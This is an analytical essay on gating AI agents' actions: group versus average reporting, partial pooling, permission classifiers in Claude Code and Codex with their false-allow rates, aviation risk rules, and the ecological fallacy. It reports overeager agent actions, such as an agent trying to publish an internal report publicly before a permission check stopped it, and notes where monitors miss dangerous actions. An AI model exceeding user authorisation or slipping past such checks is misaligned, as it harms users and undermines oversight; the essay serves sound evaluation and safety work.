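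Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a layer's own tests were bound to fail, since they had written those tests to check that layer. They put more weight on the other groups, most of which hardly moved, so the pattern of failures showed where the fault was. They also argue that people could mistake the small overall falls for noise, but this is less convincing for their test suite, which has no noise. A gate that blocked any fall in the overall pass rate would have caught all seven faults, but not located them. The argument is stronger for tests that run a live model. If an agent passes 90% of 238 independent tests, two runs of the suite can differ by about 5 points by chance, enough to hide four of the six smaller falls.

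The method did worse on real faults. When the developers restored two bugs they had already fixed, no group's pass rate changed, because no test covered the affected behaviour. In another incident, the agent failed to place the order in about half of the cases where a customer had explicitly confirmed it. The layer responsible had no tests. The software does at least report such a layer as "uncovered" instead of giving it 100%, and it lists four of them on every run. An average over existing tests would not show that these layers are untested.

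### Choosing the groups

Someone has to decide what counts as a group, and the obvious labels can be wrong. The items that Gringras first registered as a sycophancy test turned out to be factual questions about AI systems, such as whether a model uses self-attention. Gringras kept them as a control and added a real sycophancy test.

A correctly labelled group can also contain subgroups whose scores move in opposite directions. BBQ has ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, and others where the passage gives the answer. With the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but on the others it fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The 7.6-point loss in the table above is the average of these two changes. The scaffold seems to have made models more reluctant to name anyone, even when the passage gave the answer.

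One way to choose groups is to let the answers suggest them. Item response theory, another method from psychological testing, estimates the traits of test takers and the properties of questions together. In a common version with a single trait, the probability that a model gives the desired answer is

P(desired answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's level of the trait, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates models. Suppose two models have θ of 0.5 and 1.5, and a question has a difficulty of 1. Their chances of answering correctly are 27% and 73% if a is 2, but 44% and 56% if a is 0.5, so the question separates them well in the first case and hardly at all in the second. Versions with several traits give each question a separate value of a for each trait, which shows which traits the question depends on.

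In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute applied the theory to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. They found that three factors explain most of the variance between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. The eight benchmark scores therefore overlap a good deal. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit the model were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%.

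*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, covers 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten of them meant to measure safety. The analysis used no information about each benchmark's purpose and produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. Six benchmarks of jailbreaks and harmful requests had correlations with the safety dimension of 0.84 to 0.91 in absolute value. BBQ had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety. A low BBQ score may therefore mean that a model misreads the questions, which would fit the drop in BBQ scores under scaffolds that split or second-guess the questions.

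Questions within a single benchmark can also measure different things. In WildJailbreak, 250 of the 2,250 questions are harmless prompts that depend more on reasoning. The copyright questions in HarmBench, a test of compliance with harmful requests, also depend more on reasoning. When Ai2 used its estimates to predict whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% when it assumed the model would match its benchmark average. For ranking models on unseen questions, however, the plain average did slightly better. Ai2's models all date from March 2025 or earlier, and a different set of benchmarks could produce other dimensions.

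These analyses could reduce dozens of benchmark scores to a handful of meaningful groups, but they would be a poor way to look for dangers because they find the traits on which models differ. If every model fails at the same kind of task, those failures add no variance between models and will not show up as a factor. Similarly, ten well-chosen questions can estimate a benchmark score but miss the one prompt that causes a disastrous failure.

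A developer that controls the groups can also choose them to make its own model look safer. Ai2 warns that someone could use the estimates to remove the most informative safety questions and leave a test that an unsafe model would pass. Naming the groups before testing helps, as does publishing individual results so that outsiders can regroup them. A buyer's own records of tasks and tools may be a better source of groups than the developer's labels or a statistical model.

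### How small groups can be

Once a developer has chosen its groups, it may want a verdict on each. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts. The evaluator runs each test scenario many times and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. If the required rate is 85%, an agent that passes 90% of its runs still gets an inconclusive result after 50 or 100 runs and only just passes after 200.

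Bhardwaj fails the whole suite if any scenario fails and passes it only if every scenario passes, so strong results in one scenario can't make up for weak ones in another. Because more scenarios mean more false alarms, *AgentAssay* also applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of scenarios, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. With 50 scenarios, the one with the smallest p-value fails only if that value is 0.001 or less.

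A rule that every group must pass becomes very hard to satisfy as the number of groups grows. Suppose an agent is good enough in all 50 scenarios and has a 90% chance of a pass verdict in each. If the scenarios are independent, the agent passes the full suite about once in 200 attempts. Most of the other results would be inconclusive, and the developer would have to keep testing. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall takes about 100 runs per scenario, or 5,000 runs for 50 scenarios. At $5 to $15 for a complex run, one check costs $25,000 to $75,000.

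*AgentAssay* offers ways to save money, but its results provide little evidence about safety. In 1,250 comparisons, stopping once there was enough evidence cut the average number of runs from 100 to 22. Every pass rate stayed at 100%, which is the easiest case for stopping early. The paper also reports that "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise features of a run such as its length and use of tools, detected 86% of changes where pass rates detected none. Since no pass rate changed, the 86% refers to differences in behaviour, which may all have been harmless.

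Even large studies can have too little data once they divide it into groups. *Safety Under Scaffolding* has 92 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark with usable data. According to its advance calculation, 500 cases per combination would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 5.8 points from a 90% baseline. By the same method, detecting a fall of 2 points, the margin Gringras chose for the pooled results, would take about 3,800 cases per combination, or about 350,000 in all. Using the same questions in each condition reduces the number, but adding a second answer format would double it.

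No minimum size suits every group. Zhang and colleagues flag two groups, one with a single test and one with three, whose perfect pass rates mean very little. With live agents, ruling out a failure rate above 1% at 95% confidence takes about 300 independent runs without a failure. A group that matters enough to block a release probably deserves that many. For other groups, evaluators can publish the number of runs and the confidence interval beside each rate, or combine groups that they have no reason to treat differently.

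### Partial pooling

Defenders of averages object that results from small groups are mostly noise. Partial pooling is a compromise in which each group keeps its own estimate, but the estimate moves towards the overall mean, and moves further when the group has little data:

estimate = B × group rate + (1 − B) × overall rate, where B = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

As in the earlier formula for the error of a mean, τ² is the real variation, here between groups, and σ²/n is the noise from having only n runs. B is close to 1 if groups really differ a lot or n is large, and close to 0 if groups are much alike and n is small. The closer B is to 1, the more the estimate depends on the group's own result.

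Suppose agents fail 5% of the time overall, and the groups' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The table gives the estimates for groups of different sizes, taking σ² as 0.05 × 0.95.

| Runs in group | Failures | Group's own rate | B | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0.40 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.40 | 11.0% |
| 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.87 | 18.1% |
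| 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 0.99 | 19.8% |

Partial pooling answers much of the objection that rates for small groups are too noisy to report. A group of 20 no longer looks perfect after a lucky run or disastrous after an unlucky one, so an evaluator who searches through many groups will raise fewer false alarms. If its assumptions hold, the estimates are also closer to the truth on average than the raw rates. The evaluator can then report a figure for each group without relying on that group's raw rate alone.

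The main risk of partial pooling is that it can make a small, dangerous group look safe. The formula assumes that, before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect one group to be worse than another. That is plainly untrue of changes to a production system. For example, suppose most groups consist of routine work, with a mean failure rate of 1% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between groups, and two of the agent's ten production changes fail. Pooling with the routine groups gives an estimate of 2.7% for production changes, so a gate that allows anything below 5% would let the agent proceed.

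An evaluator can reduce this risk by pooling only similar groups. If other irreversible actions fail 15% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same ten attempts give an estimate of about 16%, and the gate would block the agent. Ten attempts are too few to show which estimate is closer to the truth, so the result depends almost entirely on the evaluator's judgement about which groups are alike. For a group where failures are serious, it is safer to publish the raw count beside the estimate, base the gate on the upper end of the interval, and run more tests before allowing the agent to act alone.

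## The case for judging each action or file on its own

A mean over all runs and a mean over one group both describe an agent's past work. Supporters of case-by-case gates argue that permission should depend on the action the agent proposes or the file it is about to change. They would let an agent with a mediocre record rename a variable but stop one with an excellent record from deleting the only copy of a database.

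### What a good record leaves out

If an agent's mistakes are reversible, its developer can let it act, watch the failure rate and tighten the rules when the rate rises. But an irreversible mistake has already done permanent damage by the time it shows up in the failure rate. Anthropic took reversibility into account when it graded real coding sessions for harm. A score of 0 meant a fully reversible action on the user's own files, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and company-wide, irreversible harm scored 10.

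A good record on routine work is also weak evidence about an unusual action, because a record is informative only to the extent that the next action resembles those in it. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the permission check stopped it. The user would have learned almost nothing about this step from a thousand successful internal uploads, because none of them could have leaked the report.

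Finally, some customers can face a much higher risk than the average. The example agent fails in 20% of production changes, although its pooled failure rate is 0.3%. If the hundred production changes belong to a hundred different customers, each of them faces a one-in-five chance of failure, and the low risk to everyone else does not help them. A defender of averages could reply that customers who don't yet know what work they will have should all prefer the agent with the lowest expected harm. That is a good argument for choosing an agent by its average, but a much weaker one for gating a single action, because by then the customer and the command are known.

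Even so, nobody can observe the risk of a single action, which either does harm or doesn't. Any estimate of that risk comes from experience with similar cases, so a case-by-case gate still relies on groups. Its advantage is that it can use much narrower groups, defined by all the information it has about the action.

### Information, estimate and threshold

A per-action gate estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and compares the estimate with a threshold. The estimate may draw on the command, the user's request, the system the action would affect and the agent's earlier actions, since a step that is harmless alone may be harmful in a sequence. A file gate works similarly, but uses a quality score for each file instead of a risk estimate.

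The threshold should depend on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, H the cost of the harm, b the cost of blocking a harmless action, a the cost of asking a person, and s the probability that the person stops a harmful action. If the person approves every harmless action, the expected costs are:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | p × H |
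| Block | (1 − p) × b |
| Ask | a + p × (1 − s) × H |

The gate should allow an action, ask a person about it, or block it, whichever has the lowest expected cost. Suppose the harm would cost $10,000, wrongly blocking an action costs $20, asking a person costs $2, and people stop half of the harmful actions they are asked about. The gate should then allow actions with a risk below 0.04%, ask about those between 0.04% and 0.36%, and block the rest. If the harm would cost only $100, it should allow actions below 4%, ask about those between 4% and about 26%, and block the rest. The gate should block an action with a 1% risk in the first case and allow it without asking in the second.

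### Permission checks in Claude Code and Codex

Deployed gates rarely do this calculation explicitly. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier outputs yes or no, and its threshold depends on the wording of Anthropic's instructions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, each action goes through a fixed order of checks, starting with rules set by the user or organisation. Most read-only actions and edits in the working directory then go ahead, because users can review and reverse the edits. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier.

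Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and tool outputs because they may contain hostile instructions. When the engineers put both back, the classifier did worse on their test of overeager actions, where the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. More information about a case therefore doesn't always produce a better verdict.

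The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick answer and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage looks at the same information again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
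| 52 real overeager actions | False allows | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False allows | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who run the agent with no checks, and arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher rate of false allows than Anthropic had reported.

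Anthropic has changed the gate since March. The classifier now runs by default on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and receives more context, such as whether any unsaved work exists before a command that could discard it. In the later study with paid testers, its false-allow rate was 11%. All of these rates are averages over test sets. A developer who wants to judge every action separately must still choose a gate based on its average performance, and needs to know how that performance varies between kinds of action.

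OpenAI's Codex has a similar gate. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and a separate reviewer agent judges requests to act outside it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests from OpenAI's internal use. The reviewer may have been right to deny some of the remaining 0.9%, so that figure is not quite a false-alarm rate. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

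### False alarms when harm is rare

The main objection to per-action gates is that when harm is rare, most alarms are false, even if the gate is fairly accurate. Suppose a gate catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful. The gate catches 90 of them and lets 10 through. It also wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless actions. A person who reviewed every flag would see about 55 false alarms for each harmful action.

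The table applies the same assumption to Anthropic's published rates for real tool calls and overeager actions. It is only an illustration, because Anthropic measured the two kinds of error on different data and the true share of harmful actions is unknown.

| Gate, per 100,000 actions | False alarms | Catches | False allows | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example gate | 4,995 | 90 | 10 | 1.8% |
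| Claude Code, first stage alone | 8,492 | 93 | 7 | 1.1% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 400 | 83 | 17 | 17% |

The second stage removes about 8,100 false alarms and lets through about ten more harmful actions. Letting those actions through reduces safety, but false alarms can also reduce it by leading people to turn the checks off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Trębacz and colleagues report a similar problem at OpenAI, where frustration with approval requests led people to give Codex full access.

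Sending fewer harmless actions to the gate can reduce false alarms. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. If the example gate also reviewed only 7.2% of actions, including all the harmful ones, it would review 7,200 of every 100,000 actions and raise 355 false alarms instead of 4,995. One flag in five would then be correct. The improvement depends on the sandbox, because harm that happens inside it would never reach the reviewer.

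### Rules for irreversible actions

For actions known to be irreversible, a developer can use a fixed rule instead of a risk estimate. Anthropic lets organisations write rules that block an action before the classifier sees it, whatever the user has asked for. Other rules always prompt the user. The classifier also has a list of hard limits that no request can override, and a longer list of destructive actions that it blocks unless the user has specifically asked for them. By default it blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but a request to force-push a particular branch does.

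Such rules need not interrupt people often. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, asking a person about every one would produce 800 questions per 100,000 actions, compared with 5,085 flags from the example gate. The classifier could not wrongly allow any of these actions, though the person reviewing them still could.

Rules have a different weakness. They cover only what their authors thought of. It is easy to write a rule for deleting a storage bucket, but much harder to write one for an ordinary message that contains a customer's confidential details. A rule also treats every action in a group alike, including the harmless ones. This makes it closer to reporting and deciding by group, with the tolerance for one group set to zero, than to judging each case.

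### Costs that differ by error

The example gate looks terrible if false alarms and false allows count equally, because it raises 4,995 false alarms to prevent 90 false allows. It can still be worth having if a false allow does more harm than a false alarm. Blocking every flagged action is worthwhile when preventing one harm matters more than avoiding 55.5 false alarms. If each false alarm delays work by a minute, each prevented harm has to save at least about an hour of work, and preventing the loss of a database would save far more.

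About 1 in 9,500 of the actions the gate allows is harmful. If a harm would be more than about 9,500 times as bad as a false alarm, the gate's approval isn't enough, and the developer should block that kind of action altogether or find a better check.

When a false accept costs much more than a false reject, it makes sense to tolerate false alarms, but a gate that can't reliably tell good cases from bad ones may end up rejecting everything. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) reports this result for AI reviewers of code patches. In its design, a model estimates the risk that a patch is bad, and ordinary code applies a threshold calculated from the costs of each kind of error. When both kinds cost the same, the system accepted 58% to 68% of patches and lowered the average loss. When a false accept cost ten times as much as a false reject, every version of the system rejected every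 patch. At that ratio, a patch must have less than a 1 in 11 chance of being bad to be accepted, and the reviewers apparently couldn't identify patches that safe.

Developers can also make each false alarm less disruptive. In the Codex snapshot, the agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent is instructed to do one or the other whenever the reviewer denies a request. Anthropic similarly says that a false alarm in Claude Code usually requires only a single retry.

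### Asking a person

Asking a person seems the natural way to handle uncertain cases. Claude Code does this after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A gate with a 5% false-alarm rate would reach the limit of 20 after about 400 harmless actions, while one with a 0.4% rate would take about 5,000. The fallback works best with a gate that rarely raises false alarms, because users then see few questions.

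People also become less attentive as the questions accumulate. Anthropic's paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. The earlier cost example assumed that people stop half of the harmful actions they are asked about. If they stop only 17%, asking is the best choice in that example only for risks between about 0.12% and 0.22%. If they stop 5%, asking is never the best choice, and the gate should allow or block the action without asking.

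The testers weren't working on their own projects, and the dangerous command appeared unmarked among routine prompts. People might do better if they saw only a few flagged actions, each with a reason. Ordinary use hints at this, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. Plans give people more to disagree with, so attention doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, approval is more likely to be a useful check if people are asked for it rarely and on substantial decisions.

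### Average and specific risk in aviation

Aircraft regulators have had to decide whether a low average is enough when some cases are much more dangerous than others. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets limits for the average probability of a failure per flight hour. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this as the number of times a failure should occur over the life of all aircraft of one type, divided by their total flight hours. The limit depends on severity:

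| Severity of the failure | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin | about 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion or less |

A fleet-wide average can hide a few aircraft in a dangerous condition. A latent failure is one that neither the crew nor the aircraft's monitoring detects when it happens, such as the loss of a backup system. The aircraft flies normally, but one more failure could destroy it. An FAA task notice (2006) distinguishes average risk from "specific risk", which is the risk an aircraft faces under certain conditions, such as after a latent failure.

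For example, suppose a backup has silently failed on 1 flight in 10 million, and an aircraft without it has a 1% chance per hour of a second, catastrophic failure. The average risk across all flights is 1 in a billion per hour, which meets the limit, but anyone on an aircraft with the failed backup faces a 1% risk every hour. When the FAA announced new rules in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), it acknowledged that the existing rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a dangerous latent failure.

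The new rules keep the limit on the average and add two more for catastrophes that need only two failures, at least one of which could be latent, meaning it could stay hidden for more than one flight. One limits the probability that the latent failure is present, and the other limits the remaining risk when it is. In the FAA's simplest example, the latent failure is present 1 time in 1,000, so the remaining risk must be no more than about 1 in a million per hour to keep the average at 1 in a billion. If the remaining risk is 1 in 100,000 per hour, the latent failure may be present only 1 time in 10,000. Designers must first show that they could not practically avoid the problem with better monitoring or another backup. In the working group whose 2010 recommendations led to the rules, seven members dissented on latent failures, although the group agreed on ageing and wear.

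A developer could set two limits for an agent, such as a mean failure rate of at most 0.5% and an estimated risk of at most 5% for any action it takes without approval. The example agent's pooled rate of 0.3% meets the first limit, but its production changes have a 20% risk and would need approval. The limit on the mean is still necessary because an agent with a 1% risk on every action would always stay within the 5% limit but would cause about 10,000 failures in a million actions.

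The comparison with aircraft has limits, because aircraft engineers can often calculate the risk of a second failure from the known reliability of parts. An agent's gate has to rely on a classifier, whose error rate on rare actions may be estimated from a few dozen examples. Another FAA requirement may therefore be easier to adopt. Designers must assume that any single part can fail, however reliable it is, and ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. For an agent, that would mean keeping backups it has no permission to delete, so that one false allow cannot destroy both the data and its backups.

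## Does a pattern across groups hold for single cases?

Every gate estimates risk from a group of similar cases, and often the evidence is even less direct because it relates one group average to another. A developer may notice that repositories with more poor-quality files have more failed edits, or that agents with higher average marks from an automated judge finish more tasks. These patterns don't establish that an edit to a poor-quality file is more likely to fail, or that an output with a high mark is more likely to be good, though either may be true. Drawing such conclusions from the averages alone is the ecological fallacy. As the political scientist Gary King explains in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), "ecological" refers to statistics about an environment, such as a county, from which researchers try to learn about the people in it.

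### Robinson's census figures

Sociologists in the 1930s and 1940s often had data only for areas, and many tacitly treated correlations between areas as correlations between people. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, Robinson tested this assumption using the 1930 US census, from which he could calculate both kinds of correlation for the same population. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.

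| Unit | Being Black and being illiterate | Being foreign-born and being illiterate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 census divisions | 0.946 | −0.619 |
| 48 states | 0.773 | −0.526 |
| 97 million people aged 10 or over | 0.203 | 0.118 |

Illiteracy was much more common among Black people (16.3%) than white people (2.7%), but most Black people could read and most illiterate people were white. The individual correlation between race and illiteracy is therefore weak, though someone who saw only the nine divisions would think that race almost determined whether a person could read.

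For foreign birth, the correlation with illiteracy even changes sign between divisions and individuals. Divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, yet 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the country. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in regions where native-born people were more likely to be literate.

Robinson's tables also show how much the relation between race and illiteracy varied by region. In the Middle Atlantic states, 3.7% of Black people and 3.5% of white people were illiterate, and the correlation works out to almost exactly zero. It is below 0.04 in each of the four divisions for which he prints the counts. In the other five divisions combined, which include the whole South, 19.2% of Black people and 2.9% of white people were illiterate. The national correlation between individuals is therefore a poor guide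 to most regions, and the correlation between divisions to any of them.

### Splitting the covariance

A short derivation explains these results. Suppose each instance has two measurements, x and y. For an edit, x could be 1 if the file is of poor quality and y could be 1 if the edit fails. The covariance of x and y is the average product of their deviations from their means, and each deviation has two parts:

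x − overall mean = (x − group mean) + (group mean − overall mean)

Do the same for y, multiply the two expressions and average over all instances. The products that mix a within-group part with a between-group part cancel, because deviations from a group's own mean add up to zero in that group. This leaves

total covariance = between-group covariance + within-group covariance

The first term on the right uses only the group means, weighted by group size. The second is the average covariance within the groups. It can have any size, or the opposite sign from the first term, without changing any published group average.

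Dividing by the standard deviations turns this into a relation between correlations, which is a rearranged form of Robinson's main equation:

r = √(ab) × rₑ + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) × rᵢ

Here r is the correlation over all individuals, rₑ is the ecological correlation between group means, and rᵢ is the correlation inside groups. The shares of the variance of x and y that lie between groups are a and b. If a and b are both 5%, an ecological correlation of 0.9 adds only 0.045 to r, and the rest of r must come from inside the groups.

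Robinson showed that the individual correlation r and the ecological (group-level) correlation rₑ can be equal only if the correlation inside groups is at least as strong as the correlation over everyone. He considered this very unlikely, since people in the same area tend to resemble each other. He concluded that ecological correlations are not valid substitutes for individual ones.

That verdict is fair for correlations but a little too harsh for differences in risk. Suppose that in every repository, edits to poor files fail 4 percentage points more often than edits to good files, and that the repositories are otherwise alike. A repository with 10 points more poor files will then have 0.4 points more failures, so a regression line through the repositories has the right slope. Despite this small effect, the correlation between repositories (the ecological correlation) could be close to 1,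 because averaging over thousands of edits removes most of the chance variation in each repository. The correlation between single edits stays near zero. The slope is wrong when repositories also differ in something that affects failures and is correlated with file quality, such as the difficulty of the work.

### Limits set by the totals

Without data on individual cases, arithmetic still excludes some answers. If a share p of edits goes to poor files, the overall failure rate F must satisfy

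F = p × f₁ + (1 − p) × f₂

where f₁ is the failure rate on poor files and f₂ the rate on good ones. Both rates must lie between 0 and 1. Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out in 1953 that f₁ therefore cannot exceed F/p, or 1 if that is smaller, and cannot fall below (F − (1 − p))/p, or 0 if that is larger.

Suppose 10% of files are poor, agents spread their edits evenly over all files, and 5% of all edits fail. The failure rate in poor files could then be anywhere from 0%, if every failure happened in a good file, to 50% (0.05/0.10), if every failure happened in a poor one. A developer cannot narrow this range from the totals alone. The range for good files is much smaller, from 0% to 5.6%, because they receive 90% of the edits.

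Totals for each repository can narrow the range. The two invented repositories in the table below produce the same overall figures, and the last two columns give one set of failure rates that would fit them.

| | Edits | Edits to poor files | All edits that fail | Possible rate, poor files | Possible rate, good files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository A | 5,000 | 2% | 6% | 12% | 5.9% |
| Repository B | 5,000 | 18% | 4% | 8% | 3.1% |
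| Both | 10,000 | 10% | 5% | 8.4% | 4.6% |

Repository A has 300 failures but only 100 edits to poor files, so at least 200 of its failures were in good files. This lowers the highest possible failure rate for poor files across both repositories from 50% to 30%. The lowest possible rate stays at 0%. It would rise only if a repository had more failures than edits to good files, which would normally require almost all of its files to be poor.

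In the scenario shown, edits to poor files fail about twice as often as edits to other files in each of the two repositories. But the repository with more poor files has fewer failures, so a developer who compared only the repositories might commit the same fallacy and decide that poor files are safer. Poor files also do worse when all 10,000 edits are combined, so this is not Simpson's paradox.

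Researchers can often narrow the limits by making an extra assumption about how failure rates vary with a group's mix. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* tests this on 8,430 data sets whose true values are known. For the 88% of real data sets that met the method's conditions, the range shrank by about 44% on average and still contained the true value about 99% of the time. This helps, but a range of 0% to 50% would still be 28 points wide after a 44% reduction.

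### King's method and its critics

The simplest way to get a single estimate instead of a range is to draw a regression line through the groups and extend it to a group made up entirely of poor files. In the two repositories above, the failure rate falls by 2 points as the share of poor files rises by 16 points, so the line predicts a failure rate of −6.25% on poor files. The statistician Leo Goodman described this regression in 1953 and warned about its main assumption.

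King's 1997 method prevents impossible answers by combining the regression with the Duncan–Davis limits. In terms of the example, it has four steps:

- For each repository, list the pairs of failure rates (f₁ for poor files, f₂ for good ones) that fit its totals. On a graph, these pairs form a straight line.
- Assume that the true pairs for all repositories come from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0% and 100%.
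- Find the centre and spread of the distribution that best fit all the lines together.
- For each repository, estimate where on its own line the true pair probably lies, then average the estimates by size.

King presented this as a method that "works in practice" and compared its estimates with known figures for voter registration, poverty and literacy. He conceded that no method could be accurate in every case, because the information about individuals is missing. His book includes diagnostic tests and extensions for data that don't fit the basic model.

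Critics answered that the method works on some data sets and fails on others, and that the diagnostics don't reliably show when it fails. King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied to one such review, by David Freedman and colleagues. He welcomed the debate but objected that the review contained misrepresentations.

Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, show that King's basic model needs the same assumption as Goodman's line, which is that the rates within a group do not, on average, depend on the group's mix or size. The two repositories violate this assumption because poor files fail 12% of the time where they are rare and 8% of the time where they are common. The bell-shaped distribution makes the estimates more precise if the assumption holds, but it does not make the assumption true.

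Kuriwaki and McCartan then state a weaker condition that is enough for an accurate estimate with sufficient data. The rates may vary between groups, as long as they don't depend on mix or size among groups that are alike in every measured respect. An analyst might, for example, compare only repositories with the same programming language, age and difficulty of work. The analyst can't verify this condition from group totals either. Controlling for more characteristics makes it more plausible but can leave too little variation in file quality to estimate anything.

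North Carolina's voter file records the race and party of 5.1 million registered voters, so researchers could test several methods against the true figures. In the file, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method, given only precinct totals, put the gap at 72 points. A newer method that controls for income, education, age, density and distance to a city reduced the error by about 6 points. Every method overestimated the Democratic share among Black voters. This was partly because Black voters in heavily Black precincts, which had the most influence on the fitted line, were more likely to be Democrats than Black voters elsewhere.

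A developer could easily run into the same problem. The few repositories made up almost entirely of poor files would strongly influence the estimate for poor files in general, even though those repositories may be old systems where any edit is risky. The North Carolina methods did get the direction right, so an ecological estimate may be good enough for deciding what to investigate. But an error of 18 points is far too large for setting a gate's threshold.

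### Packages, files and methods

Software engineers face this choice of level whenever they study bugs. A program consists of packages that contain files, which contain methods (small named blocks of code), and researchers can measure quality at each level. In *Ecological inference in empirical software engineering*, Posnett, Filkov and Devanbu (2011) brought the ecological fallacy to their field's attention. They used defect and development records from 18 open-source projects to illustrate how a finding about packages can mislead people about files. The risk applied both to models that predict defects and to tests of hypotheses about what causes them.

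Part of the problem is how researchers build the higher-level figures, often by adding up the values for each method. *Investigating the Impact of Metric Aggregation Techniques on Defect Prediction* (2015) notes earlier evidence that summing probably inflates the correlation between size and complexity. Suppose length and complexity are uncorrelated across methods. A file with 40 methods will still have more lines and more total complexity than a file with five. If files have 20 methods on average with a standard deviation of 15, and each measure's standard deviation across methods equals its mean, the correlation between file totals is 0.92, entirely because files differ in their number of methods.

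In *Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics*, Majumder, Mody and Menzies (2020) rechecked small-scale findings about defect prediction, including some about the level of measurement, on 722,471 commits from 700 projects. Some of the earlier conclusions held up, so aggregation does not always mislead, but a developer can't tell from the package-level result alone whether it does so in a given case. The same caution applies when a gate uses a per-file score such as CodeHealth to decide on a single edit.

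### Judges that can rank agents but not outputs

Evaluators often use a language model to grade agents' work. In *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, Alan Mishler measured how well such judges perform at two levels. Mishler works at TensorZero, which sells software for improving AI agents. He ran 25 agents with different prompts and models on each of five tasks and collected 50 outputs per agent. For each task, a program could compute a true score, such as whether the agent won a game of Wordle.

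The correlation across agents compares each agent's average mark with its average true score. For the correlation within agents, Mishler subtracted each agent's averages from its individual marks and true scores, then correlated the differences. These are the two correlations in Robinson's equation, rₑ and rᵢ. He also calculated how often the judge's averages put two agents in the right order.

| Task | Correlation across agents | Correlation within agents | Pairs ranked correctly |
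|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.97 | 0.81 | 97% |
| Wordle | 0.96 | 0.41 | 87% |
| Extracting names from text | 0.75 | 0.08 | 82% |
| Extracting data from confidentiality agreements | 0.43 | 0.28 | 64% |
| Managing a business | 0.50 | 0.22 | 64% |

The Wordle judge is excellent for choosing an agent but poor for checking a single game. If agents won half their games and the judge approved half of all games, a correlation of 0.41 would mean that about 30% of its verdicts were wrong.

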